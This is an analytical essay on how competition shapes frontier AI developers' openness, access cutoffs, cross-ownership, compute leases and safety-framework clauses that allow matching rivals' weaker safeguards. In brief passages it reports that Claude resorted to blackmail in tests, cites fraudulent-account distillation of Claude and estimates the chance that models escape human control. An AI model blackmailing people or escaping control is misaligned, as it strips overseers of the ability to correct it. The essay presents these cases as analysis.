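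A company that is behind has a further reason to publish its model. Few customers will pay for the fourth-best model, so giving it away loses little revenue, and a free model puts pressure on the leaders to cut prices. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told the news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed protects a lead only temporarily. He thought a company loses little by publishing and that doing so helps it recruit. He also described openness as more cultural than commercial, so profit may not be the whole explanation.

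Companies often attach conditions to the models they publish. Meta's licence for Llama required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which excluded Meta's largest competitors from the free offer. The French developer Mistral let anyone use its first model commercially in 2023, but from February 2024 it offered the stronger Mistral Large only through paid access. Researchers could download the next version for free, while businesses that wanted to run it themselves needed a paid licence. In December 2025, when strong Chinese models were available for free, Mistral made Mistral Large 3 free to download for commercial use as well.

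### Do developers open when behind and close when ahead?

Mistral's history suggests that developers stop sharing their models once they are ahead, but Meta's doesn't. Meta published Llama's weights through 2025, then released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own apps and an API. It was not ahead at the time, and in July the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, still trailed the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic on a coding leaderboard, according to Fortune (2026). The change in what Meta sold mattered more. Once it offered businesses access to Muse Spark, free weights would have competed with its own product.

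Meta also gave a safety reason. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that, according to sources, Meta planned to publish versions of its new models eventually, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the models didn't add new levels of safety risk. Delaying publication by a few months would serve either purpose.

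Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its own larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, and did so on 15 October, as Meta announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By then Meta had stronger models, called Muse Wonder, which it offered only through its own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

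Muse Spark Open gave competitors little that they couldn't already download. In Meta's own test results, it scored 76.4 on a coding test where Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 85, although Meta's model did better on a test of choosing and using tools. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, but if the gap is still only a few months, a model loses much of its commercial value soon after release, and its developer gives up little by publishing it then.

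OpenAI was one of the leading developers when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Those models are free for commercial use, but OpenAI kept its flagship models closed. How a model compares with its developer's paid products therefore seems to predict openness better than the developer's position in the race. DeepSeek is an exception, because in January 2025 it published the weights of R1, its strongest model at the time, while also selling access to it, though at very low prices.

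Safety affected how Meta published Muse Spark Open, though not necessarily when. The company gave the model extra safety training because people would run it outside the controls on Meta's own services. Zuckerberg has also said that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

### How a customer's experience affects openness

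Xu and colleagues offer a different explanation for openness, based on what a customer learns by using an AI model. They analyze a case in which a developer sells access to a business that adapts the technology for its own users, as Cursor does for programmers. A second developer arrives later with a competing model. The first developer sets a fee and decides how open to be. Openness here covers documentation, tools and usage rights as well as weights.

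Openness makes the first developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the business uses it more. But published tools and methods can also be reused with the competing model, which makes it easier to leave. Experience works in the opposite direction. The business learns where the first model fails and how best to instruct it, and it would lose the benefit of that knowledge by switching. The developer's most profitable strategy depends on how much the business learns:

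| Learning from use | Fee | Openness | What the business does later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak ("Harvest")** | High | Full | Switches to the new developer |
| **Stronger ("Defend")** | High | Restricted | Stays |
| **Strongest ("Dominate")** | Low | Greater, but still partial | Stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the business would cost the developer too much revenue, so it earns what it can before the business leaves. Once learning makes the business worth keeping, the developer publishes less to make switching harder. When learning is very strong, a low fee encourages the business to build up so much experience that the developer can publish more again.

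A developer might therefore be open because it expects to lose its customers or because it is confident of keeping them. An outsider couldn't tell which from the published tools alone, but the fee would be a better clue.

Forcing a developer to be fully open can also backfire. A developer using the low-fee strategy could no longer keep the business as a customer, so it would raise the fee while it still could. The business might then adapt the model less than before, despite having better tools. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss to society exceeds the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if the business can carry its experience over to the new model.

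The model holds the quality of each developer's AI model fixed, so it can't show whether Meta would have kept its AI model closed if that model had been better. It also leaves out accidents, so it shows only how openness would vary if developers ignored safety altogether.

### Why OpenAI sells to a company that competes with it

Cursor buys models from several developers and offers them to programmers in one coding tool. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which also owns the developer of Grok, completed a $60 billion takeover of Cursor, making it part of a direct competitor of its suppliers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported in July that SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor.

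Two weeks after SpaceX took over Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November and would not provide future ones. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It cited the conduct of two companies that are now part of SpaceX, saying that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added that, as AI became more capable, it had a "new level of accountability" for the use of its forthcoming model, Astra.

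Market analysts at IDC saw a commercial motive, arguing in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access into a means of competition and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The safety reason also did not fully explain the decision. Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by opening their own accounts and paying standard prices, so OpenAI was not trying to keep its models out of a SpaceX product altogether.

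OpenAI never carried out its plan to cut off Cursor's access. It extended access when the deadline arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor, now called Grok Build, received the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said that the deal put stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made it possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

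TechCrunch suggested commercial reasons for the reversal, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats them as unconfirmed. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before going public, and SpaceX had reason to keep popular models in a product that had just cost it $60 billion. SpaceX might also have hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI.

A hypothetical example shows why a developer might supply a competitor, threaten to stop, and then change its mind. Suppose a coding tool brings OpenAI $300 million a year in profit. If OpenAI cut the tool off, a third of that business would move to OpenAI's own Codex, so OpenAI would lose $200 million. Suppose also that the tool's owner could use the outputs of OpenAI's models to train a rival model, which would cost OpenAI $1 billion, and that cutting the tool off would prevent this.

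- If the chance of such copying is 30%, the expected damage is $300 million, and OpenAI should cut the tool off.
- If new protections reduce the chance to 10%, the expected damage is $100 million, and OpenAI should keep selling.

OpenAI's stated reason is hard to separate from its commercial interest in this example, because a breach of its terms would cost it money. A company seeking only profit would have demanded the same protections, though it might also have accepted weaker ones for a higher price. The terms that would show whether OpenAI made that trade are undisclosed.

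### Anthropic's refusals in 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it had given Windsurf, a coding tool company, after reports that OpenAI would buy it. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, gave two commercial reasons at a TechCrunch event: it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Cognition, a smaller company that did not sell a rival to Claude, bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained access to the latest Claude models.

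Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July, according to Wired. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid customers to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which would allow a competitor to look for Claude's faults without getting Claude's help with its own product.

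In September Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported regions. It warned that such companies could have to share data with their governments, help their armed forces or use Claude to improve competing models. Only the last of these is also a commercial concern. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Of Anthropic's three refusals, this one is the best evidence of a motive other than profit, though it also kept likely imitators away from Claude.

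### Distillation

Chinese developers got access despite the ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An ordinary heavy user could reach the average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a single account might not look suspicious. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

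Anthropic said it had identified the companies by matching internet addresses, request details and signs of shared infrastructure. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to rely on its account. The practice is also harder to condemn than the word "attack" suggests. Anthropic acknowledged that developers widely and legitimately use distillation on their own models, and Fortune (2026) noted that abuse is hard to distinguish from standard industry practice.

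Musk's testimony about xAI is stronger evidence than Anthropic's accusation because it is an admission against his own interest. It also shows that copying is not limited to Chinese companies. OpenAI nevertheless later supplied Astra to the company that now owns xAI, while Anthropic bars the Chinese developers completely. Political risk may explain some of the difference, since The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic bans use in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks".

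Anthropic argued that distilled copies can lack the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a competitor could collect Claude's answers to coding questions without collecting any examples of it refusing a dangerous request. But the commercial reason alone would have justified denying access. Even at 10 cents per exchange, 16 million exchanges would have earned Anthropic only $1.6 million, far less than a competitor could gain by copying Claude. A developer loses almost nothing by turning such customers away, so doing so is weak evidence of how much it values safety.

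Competitors did share some information about distillation. Anthropic said that in some cases other companies had confirmed its findings after seeing the same actors on their own platforms. Rivals can easily cooperate in this way because each benefits from catching the culprit and none has to reveal how its model works. OpenAI and Anthropic have also lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta has less to gain from such help for the models it publishes, since anyone can already copy them.

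### Do developers share safety methods more freely?

Developers have published many safety methods while keeping the weights of their best models secret. For example, Anthropic published constitutional AI, a technique in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic jointly warned that developers might lose the useful ability to monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering.

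Published papers are a poor measure of a company's openness, because outsiders can't count the work it doesn't publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals' models.

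Developers sometimes withhold safety research for reasons unrelated to competition. Researchers may not have time to write up a small result, and a paper about a weakness in a safeguard could help people exploit it. Developers may also have a commercial reason to withhold research if a safety method improves the product, as training on people's ratings does, or if a finding could bring bad publicity. A developer can avoid such publicity by not running the tests at all. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, many news stories presented this as a fault in Claude, although Anthropic later found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

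Customers who pay for reliability can make developers less willing to share safety methods. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) studied why self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data, and found that they treated their safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The same could happen in AI. If businesses choose the model that makes the fewest mistakes, a developer has more reason to invest in safety but also more reason to keep its methods from rivals. Developers should be more willing to share methods that prevent catastrophes, since customers pay little for that kind of safety, unless those methods also make the product better.

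### What would show that safety decided a case

A safety explanation is most convincing when the decision costs the developer money and brings no commercial benefit. Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership costs it money but also benefits it commercially. The evidence would be clearer if Anthropic had refused an equally profitable customer that had no interest in building a competing model, because of how the customer meant to use Claude.

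A developer worried about misuse should apply the same conditions to competitors as to everyone else. If Astra is too dangerous to supply without special protections, OpenAI should require them for any coding tool with similar customers and security, whoever owns it. Conditions that apply only to a competitor's products would suggest that OpenAI is mainly protecting its business.

The text of the December agreement would be the most useful evidence in the Cursor dispute. If it limits what SpaceX can store and gives OpenAI a way to check that it complies, neither of which was available in August, OpenAI's worry about its terms could explain both the threat and the reversal. If the agreement mostly repeats the old terms at a higher price, revenue is the better explanation.

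Outsiders would learn more about Meta's independent board if it rejected a release that executives wanted for commercial reasons than if it approved any number of releases. A rejection would be especially informative if the board had published its criteria beforehand and Meta accepted the decision while a competitor released a similar model.

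## Whether part-ownership and compute contracts change how rivals treat each other's safety

Google competes with Anthropic for customers, rents computers to it and owns part of it. This stake is a cross-holding, a share in one developer held by a competing developer or by an investor that also owns part of a competitor. The cross-holding gives Google less reason to take Anthropic's customers, but it also means Google gains if Anthropic profits from an unsafe product. Renting out computers creates a similar conflict, because a provider that objects to a customer's conduct risks losing that customer's payments.

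### Who owns and supplies whom

Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after Anthropic's share offering, according to an amended filing described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds convertible notes that would raise its stake to 23.8% if it converted all of them into shares. Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia*.

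Several of these companies also own part of OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and 24% in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, much of it subject to conditions, and Nvidia $30 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a New York Times story, also lists Google as an owner of OpenAI but gives no amount.

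| Investor | In Anthropic | In OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 14.7% | $50 billion pledged |
| **Google** | 13.7% | Reported, amount unknown |
| **Microsoft** | Up to $5 billion pledged | 24% |
| **Nvidia** | Up to $10 billion pledged | $30 billion pledged |

At least 95 investors have put money into both companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, which used figures from the data firm PitchBook. WIRED had earlier used PitchBook data to count roughly 90, or almost 42% of OpenAI's investors, NDTV reported. The counts are consistent, since 95 is about 41% of OpenAI's roughly 230 investors. But they are a poor measure of influence, because a small fund counts as much as a large one and the totals include investors who bought their shares from employees or early backers.

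Venture capital firms used to regard investing in two direct competitors as a conflict of interest. Sound Ventures, one of the first firms to back both OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Altman and Amodei for permission first, a person familiar with the matter told the Times.

The owners are also major suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses them, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, almost 11% of its total sales.

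### What a 14% stake does to the owner's choices

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $10 billion by cutting its safety tests, with $8 billion of that coming from one rival's profits. If the developer owns 14% of that rival, it loses $1.12 billion through its stake, so its gain falls to $8.88 billion and it has slightly less reason to cut the tests.

If the rival earns $10 billion by cutting its own tests, the owner's share is $1.4 billion. If $8 billion of the rival's gain comes from the owner's business, the owner is still $6.6 billion worse off and has a strong reason to object. But if the rival takes all its new business from other developers, the owner makes $1.4 billion if it doesn't object.

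| | Owner's result without a stake | With a 14% stake |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner cuts its tests** | +$10 billion | +$8.88 billion |
| **Rival cuts its tests and takes $8 billion from the owner** | −$8 billion | −$6.6 billion |
| **Rival cuts its tests and takes business only from others** | 0 | +$1.4 billion |

A stake of this size would rarely change the owner's decision about its own tests. It would do so only if the owner expected accidents from cutting the tests to cost it between $8.88 billion and $10 billion. Below that range, the owner would cut the tests despite the stake, and above it, the owner would keep them even without the stake. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a 14% stake would lower a follower's enmity from 1 to 0.86. If the lead is 0.2, that would raise the leader's safety only from 0.2 to 0.23.

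The stake could matter more to whether the owner objects to the rival's conduct, because in the last row the owner profits from that conduct only if it holds the stake. However, the stake also exposes the owner to losses from the rival's accidents. Google's shares in Anthropic would be worth $125 billion to $140 billion at the planned offering price. If cutting tests added one percentage point to the chance that Anthropic collapsed, Google would expect to lose about as much on its shares as the $1.4 billion it gained. If it added only 0.1 points, Google would still be more than $1.2 billion ahead.

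None of these sums counts the expected harm to outsiders, which could be larger than any figure in the table.

A share of a rival's revenue gives a company less incentive to care about the rival's safety than a share of ownership does. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a TechCrunch report that neither company has confirmed. Those payments rise with OpenAI's sales, but they don't fall directly when OpenAI has to compensate the victims of an accident. Microsoft bears some of that cost through its 24% stake in OpenAI.

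Google's stake in Anthropic gives Google a reason to compete less aggressively with it, but Anthropic has no matching stake in Google and gains as much as before from taking Google's customers. An investor such as Sequoia, which owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, would lose on one what it gained on the other if the two companies only took each other's customers. It would still have to persuade their managers to compete less aggressively.

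### Do rivals compete less when they share owners?

The best-known evidence that shared ownership weakens competition comes from American airlines, which often have the same large investment funds as shareholders. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that this overlap made tickets 3% to 7% more expensive on the average route. They also found higher prices when they used only the ownership changes caused by a merger of two asset managers, which had little to do with conditions on any particular route.

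Other economists dispute this result. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and found that the correlation came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, rather than from the ownership itself. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) studied breakfast cereal and found that prices were more consistent with each company maximizing its own profit than with companies acting in their shared owners' interests.

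It is also unclear how a fund would get managers to compete less, but Antón and colleagues (2023) suggest that it wouldn't have to give instructions. They found that managers' pay depended less on their own company's performance when the company's investors also owned more of its competitors, so these managers had less to gain from beating a rival.

The dispute over funds matters less for Google, which owns part of Anthropic directly and sets its own prices and release dates. Google could therefore take its stake into account without persuading anyone else, though a study of ticket prices can't show whether it does.

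Shared owners might also reduce harm to outsiders. Azar and colleagues (2021) found that companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned larger stakes later emitted less carbon. A fund that owns part of almost every large company loses money when one of them damages the others, so it might press an AI developer to avoid accidents that would hurt banks or hospitals. The finding is a correlation, though, and investors can measure carbon emissions much more easily than the risk from an untested model.

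### What rights the owners have

An owner that wants a rival to be safer needs some way to influence it. According to thezvi, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Google therefore can't order Anthropic to run more or fewer tests.

Contracts can give an investor influence that its shares don't. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a US Federal Trade Commission staff report from January 2025, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies obtained shares of revenue or profit and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions and to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

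The staff warned that the partnerships could harm competition by making it expensive for developers to change suppliers and by giving the cloud companies technical and business information that others couldn't get. That information could be useful for safety, because a supplier that sees how a model works and performs is more likely to notice that its developer skipped a test. The supplier would then find it harder to claim ignorance, though the report doesn't establish that any supplier had to act on what it learned.

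The report also predates OpenAI's restructuring and Microsoft's investment in Anthropic, so it isn't enough to establish what the current contracts allow.

### The Anthropic–SpaceX lease

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX. SpaceX had acquired xAI, the developer of Grok, so it was supplying a direct competitor.

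SpaceX gave up little by renting out Colossus 1. xAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX also needed the money. Its AI business lost about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $818 million, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, and the rent would bring in $3.75 billion a quarter.

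#### Price and length

SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May, when it filed to sell its own shares. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Eight days later Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had "not committed to leasing Colossus for years", as NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) quotes him. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, traced how the terms changed after that:

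| Date in 2026 | Source | Monthly price | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 May** | SpaceX's filing | $1.25 billion | On 90 days' notice |
| **28 May** | Musk's post | Not mentioned | On 90 days' notice after a 180-day lease |
| **12 June** | SpaceX's final prospectus | $1.25 billion | On 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| **26 October** | Anthropic's filing | About $3.1 billion at full capacity | On 90 days' notice after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

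Musk's account is closer to the filings than it first appears. Payments were planned through May 2029, but neither side had promised to stay that long. Under the June terms, three months plus 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days, which may be what Musk meant, but his post literally describes a lease of at least 270 days.

The lease has since grown. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029 and expected to have all the capacity in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Google now also leases compute from SpaceX for $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*.

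#### Could Musk take the computers back?

In May, Musk claimed on X that SpaceX could take its computers back if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that the press release did not include this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. SpaceX did not publish the contracts, telling the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that it didn't have to file them because they were part of its ordinary business. The filings describe a right to leave for any reason on 90 days' notice.

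Once the fixed periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can therefore end the lease over safety without a special clause. A clause about harm to humanity would matter mainly if it let SpaceX act sooner. It would also need to define harm and specify who decides, because SpaceX would benefit from shutting down a competitor's computers. Musk also gave a commercial reason for reclaiming the computers, saying SpaceX might need them back if computing power became "super tight".

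Acting on the threat could be expensive for SpaceX. Bloomberg reported in October that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. But SpaceX told the regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them itself. If that is still true, SpaceX could afford to enforce a safety condition, but it could just as easily cut off Anthropic for some other reason.

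The lease also makes it harder for Anthropic to delay a model for more tests. The rent is $3.1 billion a month, more than half of the $5.6 billion that Anthropic earned in an average month of the third quarter. During a delay, Anthropic could use the chips for existing customers or for safety research, but it would still owe the full rent while it waited for new revenue.

#### What the two sides said about each other

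In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic". By May he had met its senior staff and "was impressed", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. He said nobody there had set off his "evil detector".

The timing suggests that the deal influenced him, but his February posts attacked Anthropic's values and did not identify a fault in Claude's safeguards. He also had reasons besides rent to praise Anthropic. He was suing OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor, and he was about to ask investors to buy shares in a company that had Anthropic as a major customer.

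Anthropic safety researcher Samuel Marks called xAI "reckless" in July 2025 for releasing Grok 4 without documenting any safety tests. He wasn't speaking for the company, so his post doesn't show what Anthropic would have said without the lease. If Anthropic ignored a failure by Grok after May 2026 but criticised a similar failure by a developer it didn't lease from, the lease would be a likely cause of its silence.

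### Have investors or suppliers used their leverage?

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft used its influence over the company to support him rather than to make OpenAI safer. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

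Microsoft had no seat on that board, but its offer made the employees' threat much more believable. The episode is good evidence that an investor without a vote can still decide who runs a developer. It is weaker evidence about how Microsoft weighs safety against profit, because Microsoft had a large investment to protect and may not have known about the directors' safety concerns.

In a second case, Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, didn't follow a procedure the two companies had for protecting the public. Their joint board was supposed to review new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

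Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke more favorably of Anthropic when Nvidia invested in it. In June 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI. Five months later, when Nvidia invested, Huang praised Anthropic's "seminal work in AI safety", according to Axios. The investment did not stop Amodei from publicly opposing Nvidia's interests. In January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China, as Nvidia wanted to do, with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

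There is no well-documented case of an investor or supplier withholding money or computing power until a frontier developer improved its safety. Investors or suppliers could have applied such pressure in private, and a developer would have little reason to publicise it. In the publicly known cases, investors have used their leverage to protect their investments.

### Contract terms and conduct that would settle the question

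The contracts could show whether a part-owner or compute supplier can act on a developer's safety problems. The most useful terms would let it see a model's test results before release and suspend payments or computing power after a failure defined in the contract. An independent evaluator would have to confirm the failure, or a competitor could use the right to damage a rival. A promise not to criticise the other company would make safety problems harder to raise, and a discount that ended if the developer delayed its models would discourage it from taking time to fix them.

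Outsiders can also compare how a company treats rivals it partly owns with how it treats other rivals. Suppose Anthropic and a developer Google has no stake in both released models without the tests they had promised. If Google criticised only the other developer, its stake in Anthropic would be a plausible explanation. One case could be a coincidence, but a pattern over several years would be hard to explain otherwise.

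SpaceX's conduct will be easier to interpret after January 2027, when it can first give notice under one of the agreements. Safety would be the likely reason if SpaceX gave notice after a serious accident involving Claude, while it had no other tenant and no use of its own for the chips. If it gave notice when Grok needed more computing power, the reason would be the commercial one that Musk gave in May.

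## What developers do when a rival's safeguards are weaker

A developer that learns of a rival's weak safeguards can match them, ignore them or object to them. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability, and have reserved the right in them to match a rival's weaker safeguards. There is little evidence that developers have done so. They have objected when they had little to lose, and have mostly left it to governments to stop a careless competitor.

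### Competitor clauses

By October 2025, thirteen companies and research organisations had published a safety framework. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of the frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to rivals' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

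OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Before the update, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025).

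Anthropic's clause applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic then "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

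Neither clause was in the company's first framework, and Google DeepMind's framework changed in the same direction:

| | First framework | In force in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 2023: could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | Could lower safeguards if a rival's were not equivalent |
| **OpenAI** | 2023: no clause | Could lower safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
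| **Google DeepMind** | 2024: no clause | Could lower security if similar public models were less secure |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made comparison with other developers' models part of how they measure danger. For example, a model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Once a careless rival has released something similar, Meta's model may no longer meet that definition. Meta could then apply weaker safeguards without announcing that it was matching a rival's.

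### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped that commitment. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

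Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It will follow the stricter recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

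Anthropic's old policy held it to the higher standard unless a rival's carelessness gave it a reason to relax, but the new policy does not bind it to the industry-wide standard until its rivals accept that standard. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. But any company is always free to do that, so rivals and the public learn little from the statement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credited Anthropic with admitting the change openly but described it as the end of hard commitments. A commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if the original promise had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that in the first place. The text seems to support this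 criticism, since the first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in response to a rival's conduct only in an emergency.

OpenAI made no comparable change in the first half of 2026. In May it published an additional document to comply with laws in California and the European Union, and said the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach.

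### When matching a careless rival adds risk

The case for matching a rival's weaker safeguards is strongest for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who already has a capable AI system without safeguards gains little from a second one. This is the situation in Polborn's model, where the danger depends only on the loosest restrictions among the systems on the market.

Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this argument to hold. The terrorist has to know about the model with weaker safeguards, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A criminal might use only the best-known chatbot, or might need one model for chemistry and another for planning.

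The argument fails for accidents because more users means more accidents. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in a million each year, and one with strong safeguards harms one in ten million. A careless company has 50 million users and a careful one has 500 million, so each harms 50 people a year. If the careful company adopts its rival's safeguards, it will harm 500, and the yearly total will rise from 100 to 550. The largest developers therefore have the least justification for matching a small competitor's weaker safeguards.

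The risks of models escaping human control could add up in a similar way. If each carelessly built model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of five escapes is almost 5%, assuming the risks are independent. Williams and colleagues warn that several escaped models might also make one another more dangerous.

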